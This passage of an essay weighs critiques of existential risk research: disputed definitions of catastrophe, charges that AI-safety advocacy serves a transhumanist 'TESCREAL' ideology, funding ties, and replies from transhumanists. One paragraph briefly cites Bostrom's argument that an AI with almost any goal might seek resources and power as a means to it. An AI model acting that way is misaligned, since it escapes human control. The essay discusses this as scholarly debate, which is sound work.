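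The charge of concealment is stronger against more abstract definitions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy "humanity's longterm potential", which he takes to include all the futures open to humanity. He wants people first to reach existential security, where the risks are very low, and then to hold a "Long Reflection" about which future to pursue. The plan seems to leave room for everybody's values.

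Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to humanity's potential until they know what that potential is. Suppose a world government wants to permanently ban conscious computers. Someone who expects such minds to flourish would see the ban as a catastrophe, while someone who expects them to suffer would see it as a safeguard. Ord wants people to reduce risks first and reflect afterwards, but the government has to decide before the reflection that might settle the matter.

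Ord could reply that people can oppose an asteroid strike without a complete theory of value, because it would remove nearly every good option at once. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and largely accept it for extinction, but they expect much more disagreement about collapse and dystopia. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they see no reason why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They also note that in his final chapter Ord writes admiringly and at length about settling space and transforming humanity. His definition mentions neither, so a reader might take the term as neutral when Ord applies it with a particular future in mind. Cremer and Kemp say that a researcher can build moral assumptions into an abstract definition without noticing, and they do not accuse Ord of deceit.

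The value judgments behind a researcher's conclusions can also disappear when other people repeat them. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Part of the estimate therefore depends on which futures Ord considers wasted. People who read only the headlines will assume the figure refers to extinction alone, though they could learn otherwise from Ord's book.

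### A small group's ethics

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small and unusual group has set the terms for studying a danger to the whole species. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires. Yet their ideas have reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General.

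These surveys provide some evidence about philosophers and transhumanists but very little about who wants to prevent extinction. A Catholic who rejects consequentialism may want to avoid nuclear war as much as a consequentialist does. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, and most moral reforms began with a minority. Their evidence supports the narrower complaint that officials who adopt the concept of existential risk may also adopt a minority's view of which futures are worth having.

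The complaint becomes more serious when a policy endangers other people or restricts what they may do. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate about such policies and researchers with a wider range of values to enter the field. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform group of better individual problem-solvers. They add that voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill a large part of the electorate.

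Hong and Page studied problems that have correct answers. Their result might help an assembly estimate how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory, but it is less clearly relevant to deciding what humanity should become. Voters' concern for their own safety also does nothing for people who will be born in two centuries, whom existential risk researchers most want to protect. An assembly could still ask its members to consider later generations, but they would then have to decide how much those generations matter and at least argue for their view in public.

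### Højme on who counts as humanity

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, argues that Bostrom's case rests on maxipok, on the philosopher Derek Parfit's population ethics and on a belief in universal human values. Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills nearly everybody and one that kills everybody was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everybody would end human history. Højme suspects that Bostrom chose this way of counting because it guarantees that existential risk comes first. Højme also calls it a "ruse" to describe maxipok as a rule of thumb, since in 2013 Bostrom told altruists not to waste their efforts on "feel-good projects" when reducing existential risk could do vastly more good.

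Højme's philosophical objection comes from Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two German philosophers who wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in 1944. They argued that Enlightenment thinkers tried to free people from myth but created new myths by treating mathematics as an absolute authority and forcing everything into universal categories. Adorno held that a concept never captures everything about the things it covers. Højme applies this to Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", which he argues leaves out the actual lives of particular people even though it sounds universal.

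Højme borrows an idea from the American philosopher Judith Butler to show who is left out. Butler calls a life grievable if other people would regard its end as a loss. People who have no secure food or shelter, and no institution to support them in a crisis, become ungrievable. Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that a few spacecraft offer the only escape. He expects the rich, the powerful and the well connected to take the seats, and points out that Cold War governments planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers first.

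The example shows that, under Bostrom's definition, the deaths of about eight billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if a thousand billionaires escaped and their descendants built a flourishing civilisation. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a fair rescue and a corrupt one. But the example doesn't show that survival is a bad aim or that the poor gain nothing from efforts to prevent extinction. Bostrom recommended mapping and diverting dangerous asteroids, which would protect everyone, including people with no chance of escaping.

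Højme's claim about universal values is weaker, and some of the passages he quotes are evidence against it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. He therefore did not want programmers to give a superintelligent machine a fixed list of human values. He suggested that the machine could work out what people would want if they understood more, a method he called indirect normativity.

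Højme replies that people would have to check the machine's answer, and would then disagree about values as they did before. This is a good objection to the method, because Bostrom assumes that the informed wishes of very different people can be combined into something worth pursuing, which nobody has shown. He also concedes that the machine might serve the people whose wishes it was based on better than those left out. Still, hoping that people's values can be combined is different from assuming that people already share the same values.

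Højme relies on a universal value himself. His objection that some lives count for less than others has force only if every life ought to count. Without that principle, he could describe who would get the seats on the spacecraft but could not criticise the selection.

### Genocide and the scale of risk

Schuster and Woods also argue that Bostrom's scale makes the worst crimes in history look minor. Genocide, mass enslavement and the world wars all fall outside his definition because humanity survived them. In 2013 he printed a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods argue that this turns "humanity" into what Adorno called jargon, a word so general that it draws attention away from the suffering of actual people.

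Bostrom's classification is less dismissive of genocide than these critics suggest. He classes genocide as terminal and excludes it from existential risks only because its scope is local. He can reply that excluding it for its scope does not play down its severity.

That reply works for the classification but less well for maxipok, under which preventing a genocide matters only to the extent that it reduces the danger to humanity as a whole. The population graph is also a poor measure of what genocide destroys, because a people and its language can vanish without visibly changing the graph.

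Schuster and Woods add that genocide may meet Bostrom's own definition. Its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth forever, and this permanently reduces what humanity could become. A single genocide would rarely reduce that potential "drastically", as the definition requires. But Schuster and Woods quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who writes that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have died out in the western hemisphere. If the variety of human ways of life is a large part of humanity's potential, many such losses could together reduce that potential drastically.

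Schuster and Woods also quote Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who observes that much of what other people now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation, has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. His observation gives researchers who want to know whether societies can recover from collapse a reason to study peoples who have lived through one, though it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim that humans first became able to endanger the whole species in 1945. In 2013 Bostrom complained that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated his search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide, a literature that they say his field ignores.

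A later chapter of their book, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, takes the argument too far. It claims that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront concrete situations of suffering, such as racism and economic oppression. But an asteroid heading for Earth causes no suffering until it arrives, and people would have to start diverting it long before then.

### Separating the questions

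Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields:

- *Extinction ethics* asks whether human extinction would be good or bad, and why.
- *Existential ethics* asks which forms of society are good, both now and in the distant future.
- *The study of catastrophic risks* asks what makes global catastrophes more likely.
- *The study of extinction risks* asks what makes human extinction more likely, including through such catastrophes.

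The last two fields would be mainly scientific. An engineer would not have to decide whether humanity ought to continue in order to estimate whether a bunker would keep a thousand people alive for ten years. Researchers who disagreed about posthuman life could use the same estimate. Nobody would mistake a judgement about wasted potential for a prediction that everyone will die.

The separation would not remove all value judgements from the scientific part. Researchers would still have to decide how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe, and some set the threshold at the death of about 10 per cent of the world's population. The Holocaust killed some six million people, about a quarter of one per cent of the people then alive, so researchers who use that threshold would leave it out, as Bostrom does. Cremer and Kemp's reform therefore does little to answer Schuster and Woods's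 objection.

Cremer and Kemp admit that all risk analysis is partly subjective, and that weighing a countermeasure against its own dangers requires some existential ethics. The main benefit of separating risk analysis from ethics is that people with different ethics could agree on more of the work. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Others think humanity has value in itself, or that people have obligations to the generations before and after them. All of them have a reason to prevent an engineered plague from killing everyone, even if they don't agree that extinction is vastly worse than a war that kills most people.

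### What changes without "potential"

One can test how much depends on transhumanist values by removing "potential" from the definition and counting only human extinction. This changes the classification of some hazards, though not all, and the advice that follows from it.

| Hazard | Existential if lost potential counts? | Existential if only extinction counts? | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
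| Plague or asteroid that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Genocide of one people | Rarely, if ever | No | None; prevention needs other grounds |
| Collapse without recovery | Yes | Only if the survivors later die out | Less reason to preserve knowledge for rebuilding |
| Permanent world tyranny | Yes | No | Mass surveillance becomes easier to justify |
| Permanent halt to technology | Yes | Only if it leads to extinction | A halt becomes an option |
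| Machines peacefully replace people | Only if the result is undesirable | Yes | More reason to prevent replacement |

The first row covers much of what existential risk researchers recommend in practice. Bostrom proposed stockpiling medicines, monitoring disease and tracking asteroids, all of which people can support without wanting posthuman life. It is therefore false that the case for these policies fails without that value.

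Removing "potential" from the definition also leaves some of Bostrom's most alarming proposals in place. In 2002 he imagined a case in which tiny self-copying robots could destroy the biosphere and one country refused to accept controls on them. If persuasion failed, he wrote, other countries should be ready to use force before the robots existed. The aim would be to prevent extinction, so someone who did not care about posthumanity could make the same argument.

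Cremer and Kemp worry that governments will use fears of catastrophe to seize emergency powers, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". Their main example is nuclear war. In the United States, the danger of a sudden attack served to justify giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons, along with much greater official secrecy. Fear of mass death was enough to do this without any belief in a posthuman future. Cremer and Kemp argue, however, that the techno-utopian approach is especially open to abuse because the astronomical value it places on the future can outweigh any present sacrifice. That danger comes from the way Bostrom adds up future lives, and a field that studied only extinction would still face it if it counted those lives in the same way.

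Dropping "potential" from the definition could do most harm in the case of permanent tyranny. Bostrom's definition gives him a reason to reject a world government that prevents every plague and war by watching everyone for ever. If only extinction counted, that government would be a success. Cremer and Kemp would object to it on grounds of democracy and freedom, which belong to existential ethics. They would then have to bring back a judgement about which societies are worth having, though many more people accept that judgement than accept transhumanism.

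Technology bans are the clearest case of a policy whose evaluation depends on transhumanist values, but only if the ban is permanent. Under either definition, a fifty-year moratorium on a dangerous technology is not itself a catastrophe. Yet Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers seldom recommend moratoria. They note that Ord supports research on making artificial intelligence safe rather than delaying it, and they suspect that he and others either want the technology or assume that nobody can stop it. The second explanation is a factual belief that evidence can test. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against weather warfare, which seems to have discouraged further research into it. States may find it easier to give up a weapon of doubtful use than a profitable industry, but the example shows that bans sometimes work.

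Whether a permanent halt lowers the risk of extinction can also depend on how far ahead one looks. Cremer and Kemp report that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably no more than 0.05 per cent a century. Suppose that a total halt left humanity with a 0.05 per cent risk every century, and that continued development carried a 10 per cent risk this century but none afterwards. The halt would be much safer over the next century, but the chance of surviving *n* centuries under it would be 0.9995ⁿ, which falls below 90 per cent after about 21,000 years and below 1 per cent within a million. Two people who care only about preventing extinction would therefore disagree about the halt if one looked 10,000 years ahead and the other a million.

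Cremer and Kemp offer a sensible way to avoid much of this dilemma. They ask why people could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while giving up the most dangerous inventions. If that is possible, someone concerned only with preventing extinction would prefer a selective halt to both alternatives. Bostrom could still object that humanity would never reach technological maturity, and this objection would depend on the value he had declared.

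Even a definition based on extinction has to specify who must survive. Bostrom's 2002 wording refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, so conscious machines could continue it after the last human died. Cremer and Kemp would study the survival of *Homo sapiens*, because researchers can ask existing people what they want. But if everyone freely enhanced themselves and their descendants became a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct even though nobody had been harmed. Anyone who called that a catastrophe would be valuing membership of the species in itself, and would need to declare that value as openly as Bostrom declared his.

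## The charge that safety advocacy serves a transhumanist ideology

Some critics of existential risk research focus on who gives the warnings, who pays for them and where their ideas came from, more than on how the research defines catastrophe. In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres argue that a family of movements rooted in eugenics motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They include both people who fear AGI and people eager for it in this family. If they are right, many advocates of AI safety are promoting a transhumanist future even when they talk mainly about danger.

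### Seven movements in one bundle

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models, and who then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Torres invented the acronym to solve a practical problem. Whenever they wrote about someone who had shaped AGI research, they had to list the same overlapping affiliations:

- *Transhumanism*, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle
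- *Extropianism*, the organised movement that Max More led
- *Singularitarianism*, which expects a machine to improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people
- *Cosmism*, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which adds settling space and re-engineering the universe
- *Rationalism*, here the online community around Yudkowsky that tries to train itself out of biased thinking
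- *Effective altruism*, which uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible
- *Longtermism*, which makes improving the long-term future a key moral priority

Bostrom is Gebru and Torres's clearest example. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of their public conversation, Torres connects him with all seven ideologies. He took part in the Extropian movement, knows Goertzel as a colleague and helped to found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Goertzel co-wrote what Gebru calls the first book on AGI. She places Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, in the bundle, and notes that Musk and Thiel helped to fund the company. She says the members attend one another's conferences and join one another's movements.

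This is good evidence of a social network with a few very well connected people at its centre, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. Bostrom fits nearly every letter of the TESCREAL label, so he illustrates it well but isn't representative. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. Globaia's guide to the paper fairly acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all the views it describes, that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies that drive the race. Given that qualification, the label can't show what any particular safety researcher believes.

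### The link to eugenics

Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, in the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to change the population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering offered a faster method that parents could use for themselves. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres says scholars do not dispute that transhumanism is a "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choices to individuals, but doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

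DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes the more serious accusation that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety "to evade accountability". Part of Torres's evidence is that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a critique of speculation about AI, adds a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Grba objects that he did not withdraw the claim.

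Grba also accuses Bostrom of reviving a eugenic fear because his 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. But Bostrom also wrote there that human evolution is probably too slow for this to matter before other developments make it irrelevant, so the listing is poor evidence that the fear shaped his priorities. The email is much better evidence of the young Bostrom's attitudes. Neither the paper nor the email shows how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who now work on AI, and a list of shocking cases cannot show that they are "widespread".

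A movement's descent from eugenics does not settle whether it is wrong today. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic, was a committed eugenicist, but few people now reject contraception for that reason. Eugenicists did wrong when they sterilised people by force and ranked races and classes by worth. A transhumanist who proposes to do either deserves the same condemnation. A transhumanist who wants adults to be free to take a drug that improves their memory shares the eugenicists' aim of improving people without the worst of their practices, though the bioconservative worries about pressure and parental control remain.

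### How alarm might feed the race

Torres divides the bundle into "accelerationists" and "doomers". In this account, both groups imagine people becoming digital, living for ever and spreading through space, but they disagree over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first.

Gebru thinks their quarrel keeps producing new AI companies. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk and others announced that they had to save humanity from a badly built AGI, and founded OpenAI. Some of its staff then decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and founded Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. In 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. Gebru says he announced his own AI company the next day. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered it about two weeks before the letter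 appeared in March, which supports her point better.

This is the critics' strongest argument, because anyone can check the sequence of events. People who said they feared AGI founded companies that are trying to build it, and each new company gave the others a reason to hurry. But the sequence shows only the effect of certain founders' decisions, not that fear of AI always has this effect or that the founders were insincere. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who himself uses the acronym critically in Prospect, describes both doomers and accelerationists as sincere.

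Grba suggests that large AI companies have a commercial motive for warning about AGI. They propose that governments license only firms with strong internal controls, a group that would include them. Such a rule would protect them from competitors, so their support for it is weak evidence that they fear AGI. A worldwide ban on AGI would end their main line of business, so Grba's explanation does not cover people who call for one. He acknowledges that existential risk studies and effective altruism are "not monolithic", although most of his argument concerns their dominant strand. He also relies heavily on Cremer and Kemp for his account of that strand, so the two works should not count as independent evidence on those points.

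### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

Gebru and Torres describe a network. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists had a strategy of making their programme respectable by presenting it as humanitarian work.

Her account begins in 2002, when James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to all. Some then presented their goals as a way to save lives. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that rarely kill young people, so curing ageing would save more lives than any ordinary charity. Yudkowsky's institute made donors a similar case for superintelligent AI.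 But such large promises still made people look like techno-optimists.

Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste offered a way round this difficulty, because it made the hope of a vast future among the stars a reason to prevent disasters. Effective altruists took it up after 2010. According to Gleiberman, they attracted newcomers with malaria nets and deworming pills for the "distant poor", then taught the more committed that most people in need of help are distant in time and that AI safety should come first. She borrows the term "inoculation" for admitting a project's dangers to protect it from criticism. She argues that effective altruists, by defining what could go wrong with AGI, also spread a picture of AGI going right without arguing for it.

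As evidence for this, Gleiberman cites grants from Open Philanthropy, which distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is the main funder of effective altruism. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, in the name of safety. It also gave about $8.3 million to Irina Conboy, who studies rejuvenation by diluting blood, and almost $3 million to an MIT group that maps brains, work Gleiberman calls the first step towards digital minds. She adds that Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who received safety money, co-founded a company whose robots replace warehouse workers.

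The grant to OpenAI is strong evidence against the view that money for safety cannot speed up an AI race. The biological grants are harder to interpret. People wanted to treat the diseases of old age long before transhumanism, and maps of the brain are useful to neurologists. Gleiberman also lists about $4.7 million for the MIT laboratory of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has warned about engineered pandemics. She chose these grants as illustrations and does not claim to give a full account, so they cannot show how much of the money advanced transhumanist aims and how much bought malaria nets.

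A deeper problem with her theory of inoculation is that almost nothing a transhumanist could say would count against it. If he praises AGI, she can say he wants it, and if he warns against AGI, she can say he is protecting it from attack. To be testable, the theory must include some conduct that only a sincere person would choose, and the obvious candidate is a demand to stop developing AGI.

Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. But in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. A campaign to make AGI seem inevitable would be unlikely to call for a halt. Gleiberman is right that such people still hope for a technologically advanced future, and a reader who does not share that hope may want a much longer halt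 than they do.

The Trojan horse metaphor also requires concealment, but Bostrom declared his transhumanism in his first paper on the subject. A donor who gave money for malaria nets may well not have read that paper, and might reasonably feel misled by an organisation that expected to change her priorities later. Whether donors were misled in this way depends on what recruiters told people and when. Hughes's advice is weak evidence about this because he was writing for transhumanists, years before effective altruism existed, and he wanted public regulation and equal access rather than a movement devoted to the far future.

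### Torres's change of mind

Torres was writing in defence of transhumanism by 2009 and then spent years in the longtermist community. They recall that people there struggled to get anyone in power to pay attention to superintelligence.

In the conversation that Truthdig published, Torres gives several reasons for leaving. Reading scholars who were not white men made the techno-utopian vision seem impoverished. Studying population ethics convinced Torres that the arguments for longtermism were weaker than its influence on governments and billionaires would suggest. Torres also learned from histories of utopian movements how they had turned violent, and asks "what means are off the table?" if the ends justify the means and the end is utopia.

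A change of mind by someone who knows a movement well deserves attention, but it cannot settle a dispute about ethics, since other people have studied the same population ethics and stayed in the movement. The warning about violence applies more generally, to anyone who pursues an enormously valuable goal and is willing to weigh harms against benefits without limits. Torres accepts that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian, so the warning does not apply to everyone in the bundle.

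More has long complained that critics misrepresent transhumanists on this point. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* he denies that they want a perfect and finished society, and he prefers the word "extropia" for one that keeps improving. He also rejects the accusation that they loathe the human body. His reply fairly describes his own writing, but it is less reassuring as a safeguard, because people can also do terrible things for the sake of endless improvement. His opposition to coercion is a better safeguard, though several other members of the bundle do not share it.

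Torres's later objection is more radical. Torres expects posthumans to take over the resources that humans need, so creating them would in practice end humanity, whatever their creators intended. On this view, even an AI that did exactly what Bostrom hoped would lead to human extinction, only more slowly. Anyone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive would then have to oppose the safe version of the project as well as the dangerous one.

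### Replies from transhumanists

Milan Ćirković (2026) answers this argument in *The penalty of Adams*, though he is replying to another writer. Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom. His essay reviews *The Revolt Against Humanity* by the critic Adam Kirsch and *More Everything Forever* by the science journalist Adam Becker. Kirsch treats transhumanists as the counterparts of environmental thinkers who would welcome a world without people. Ćirković replies that new forms of life do not have to wipe out old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, microbes that cannot use oxygen survived the rise of those that can, and birds prospered alongside mammals.

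These examples refute the claim that replacement is inevitable, but they give humans only limited reassurance. Many of the microbes that oxygen poisons now live in mud or inside animals' guts. Competition is usually worst between species that need the same things, and the Neanderthals, the closest relatives of modern humans, are extinct. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists do not consider the extinction of ordinary humanity necessary, unavoidable or desirable. That is probably true, but Torres is predicting what would happen, whatever transhumanists want. The microbe examples and the remark about resources can't settle whether humans would survive, because that depends on how powerful posthumans became and what restrained them.

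Ćirković argues against Becker that critics cannot call superintelligence an impossible fantasy and also demand strict regulation to prevent it. But the two positions are consistent if the regulation addresses harms caused by trying to build it. Gebru, for example, objects to the race to build AGI because of what she says companies do in the process, such as taking artists' work and paying Kenyan workers to sift through disturbing text. These objections apply whether or not AGI is ever built.

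In 2023, Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh replied on behalf of left-wing transhumanists. They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. The history supports their complaint about lumping. Bernal and Haldane expected the end of capitalism, the Extropians wanted private police, and Hughes himself wants the state to make enhancement available to everyone. A single label hides a dispute about property and government that most voters would think more important than anything these thinkers have in common.

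It is wrong to call Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory. They describe friendships, donations and publications that the participants never hid, and a network can influence events without a secret plan. The term comes closer to fitting the argument of Gleiberman, who accuses the leaders of effective altruism of deliberate deception.

### When origins count as evidence

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. R. A. Fisher, the biologist whose theorem Beff borrowed, illustrates both the fallacy and its limits. He was a eugenicist who held a chair in eugenics in London, and he invented statistical methods that researchers across the sciences still use. They don't need to trust Fisher to use these methods, because anyone can check the mathematics. In the 1950s, while the tobacco industry was paying him as a consultant, he argued that the evidence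 did not show that smoking causes lung cancer. Readers who could not assess the studies themselves had good reason to give his opinion less weight.

Origins are relevant, then, when people must rely on someone's judgement. Suppose that people who hope for a posthuman future and earn their living from AI risk would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. The ratio of these figures, 90/80, determines how much their alarm should change a listener's estimate. A listener who had put the probability of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to only about 11 per cent. For an outsider who would raise the alarm 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it were not, the ratio is 6, and the same listener should move from 10 to 40 per cent.

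The calculation also shows that a suspicious origin proves little. At worst, a biased warning gives the listener no information, so her estimate stays at 10 per cent. The bias is not evidence that AI is safe, and it matters only for testimony. Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, and the soundness of that argument does not depend on who wrote it or who paid for it. Grba does attack an argument of this kind directly, objecting that software built to pursue one goal could not adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But the objection does not address Bostrom's claim, which is that machines might seek power as a means to other goals. Bostrom's probability estimates are different, because he described his figure of at least 25 per cent for existential disaster as a subjective opinion. A reader may reasonably ask who holds that opinion and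 why.

Agreement among people who learned their views from one another should also count for less than agreement among people who reached them independently. If a hundred researchers fear AI because they all read *Superintelligence*, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the book's arguments. Gebru and Torres's evidence about shared conferences and offices is most useful here, because it gives a reason not to count the members of a close community as independent experts.

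Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, do not easily fit this pattern. Torres remembers how hard it was to interest them in superintelligence, and Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle. Both later became alarmed. In response to an essay by Bengio about "rogue AI", Gebru wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL and had cited Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). If citing Bostrom and fearing AI are enough to make someone a member, then everyone who fears AI for similar reasons belongs to the bundle by definition, and the label does not explain their fear. Gebru could argue instead that Bengio got the worry from people in the bundle. That would make his view less independent, but he is as well placed as anyone to judge their technical arguments.

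### One bundle and opposite policies

Members of the bundle want governments to do very different things. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would stop AGI, by force if necessary. Andreessen regards slowing AI as a form of murder. Hughes wants public regulation, and More wants liability and insurance. A belief they all share cannot explain why they disagree. In Torres's own account, the split comes from different estimates of the danger. Different views about government and about whose lives count must explain much of the rest.

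The bundle may still explain what its members have in common. Most of them think machines far more intelligent than people are a serious possibility, and that their arrival would matter more than almost anything else. Gebru objects to the attention this absorbs. She recalls Hinton telling CNN that her concerns about language models were minor compared with his own. She argues that a billionaire who hears that he must save the species will find it easy to ignore racial discrimination in his factory. Her argument is plausible, and it would matter even if every safety advocate were sincere. But showing that worry about extinction has reduced concern about discrimination, rather than drawn more attention to AI generally, would require evidence about budgets, laws and newspaper coverage.

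### The values of the critics and the accelerationists

Gebru and Torres are fairly open about their own values. Torres cares about future generations but denies any duty to settle space and create as many people as possible. Gebru gives priority to people whom companies exploit now. She says effective altruism bothered her from the start because its followers think about an abstract "global something" instead of connecting with the people around them. She is favoring nearby attachments over impartial concern, a preference that a malaria patient far from any donor might not share.

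Gleiberman leaves more unsaid. She presents Abbeel's warehouse robots as a harm because they replace workers who are trying to organise. A transhumanist might welcome the robots, provided the workers shared in the gains, because nobody should have to spend a life picking parcels. She also writes sympathetically of learning to live within the planet's means, and she tries to expose the hope of leaving Earth rather than argue against it. She gives readers who disagree no reason to change their minds.

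Their opponents do the same. Ćirković objects that a humanism satisfied with present human beings gives future people "no voice". Many of those people will exist only if someone decides to create them, and a person-affecting view denies that they have a claim to be created, so his objection is more than an observation about fairness. Becker had mocked Silicon Valley's "kept futurists", and Ćirković replies that Becker himself lives on a billionaire's foundation grant. Both writers treat funding as a reason to doubt an argument. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so anyone who discounts warnings from people with grants for safety research should discount his optimism too, and probably by more, since he has much more money at stake.

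### Evidence that would test the charge

Complete funding records would help test the charge that safety is a cover. Someone would have to classify every grant from the main donors by whether it paid for building more capable AI, making AI safer, campaigning for a halt, extending life, or buying malaria nets. The charge would gain support if most of the money labelled "safety" had gone to building more capable AI, and lose support if donors had kept paying for campaigns against AGI while they held shares in companies that build it.

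A survey could test the claim about motive by asking people who work on AI safety whether they want posthumans to exist, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and whether they would still do the work if ordinary human life were the best anyone could hope for. If concern about AI came mainly from transhumanism, it should be much weaker among respondents who reject posthumanity than among those who want it, even when both groups hold the same technical beliefs.

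Individual cases show that concern about the dangers of AI does not require transhumanism. Gleiberman writes that she shares the common concern about AI and biotechnology but rejects Bostrom's reasons for it. Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols, instead of attempting AGI. Yudkowsky, who still hopes for enhanced human beings, also wants nobody to build AGI. Although they disagree about eugenics, the far future and what to want from technology, they would advise a laboratory planning to build AGI next year against it.
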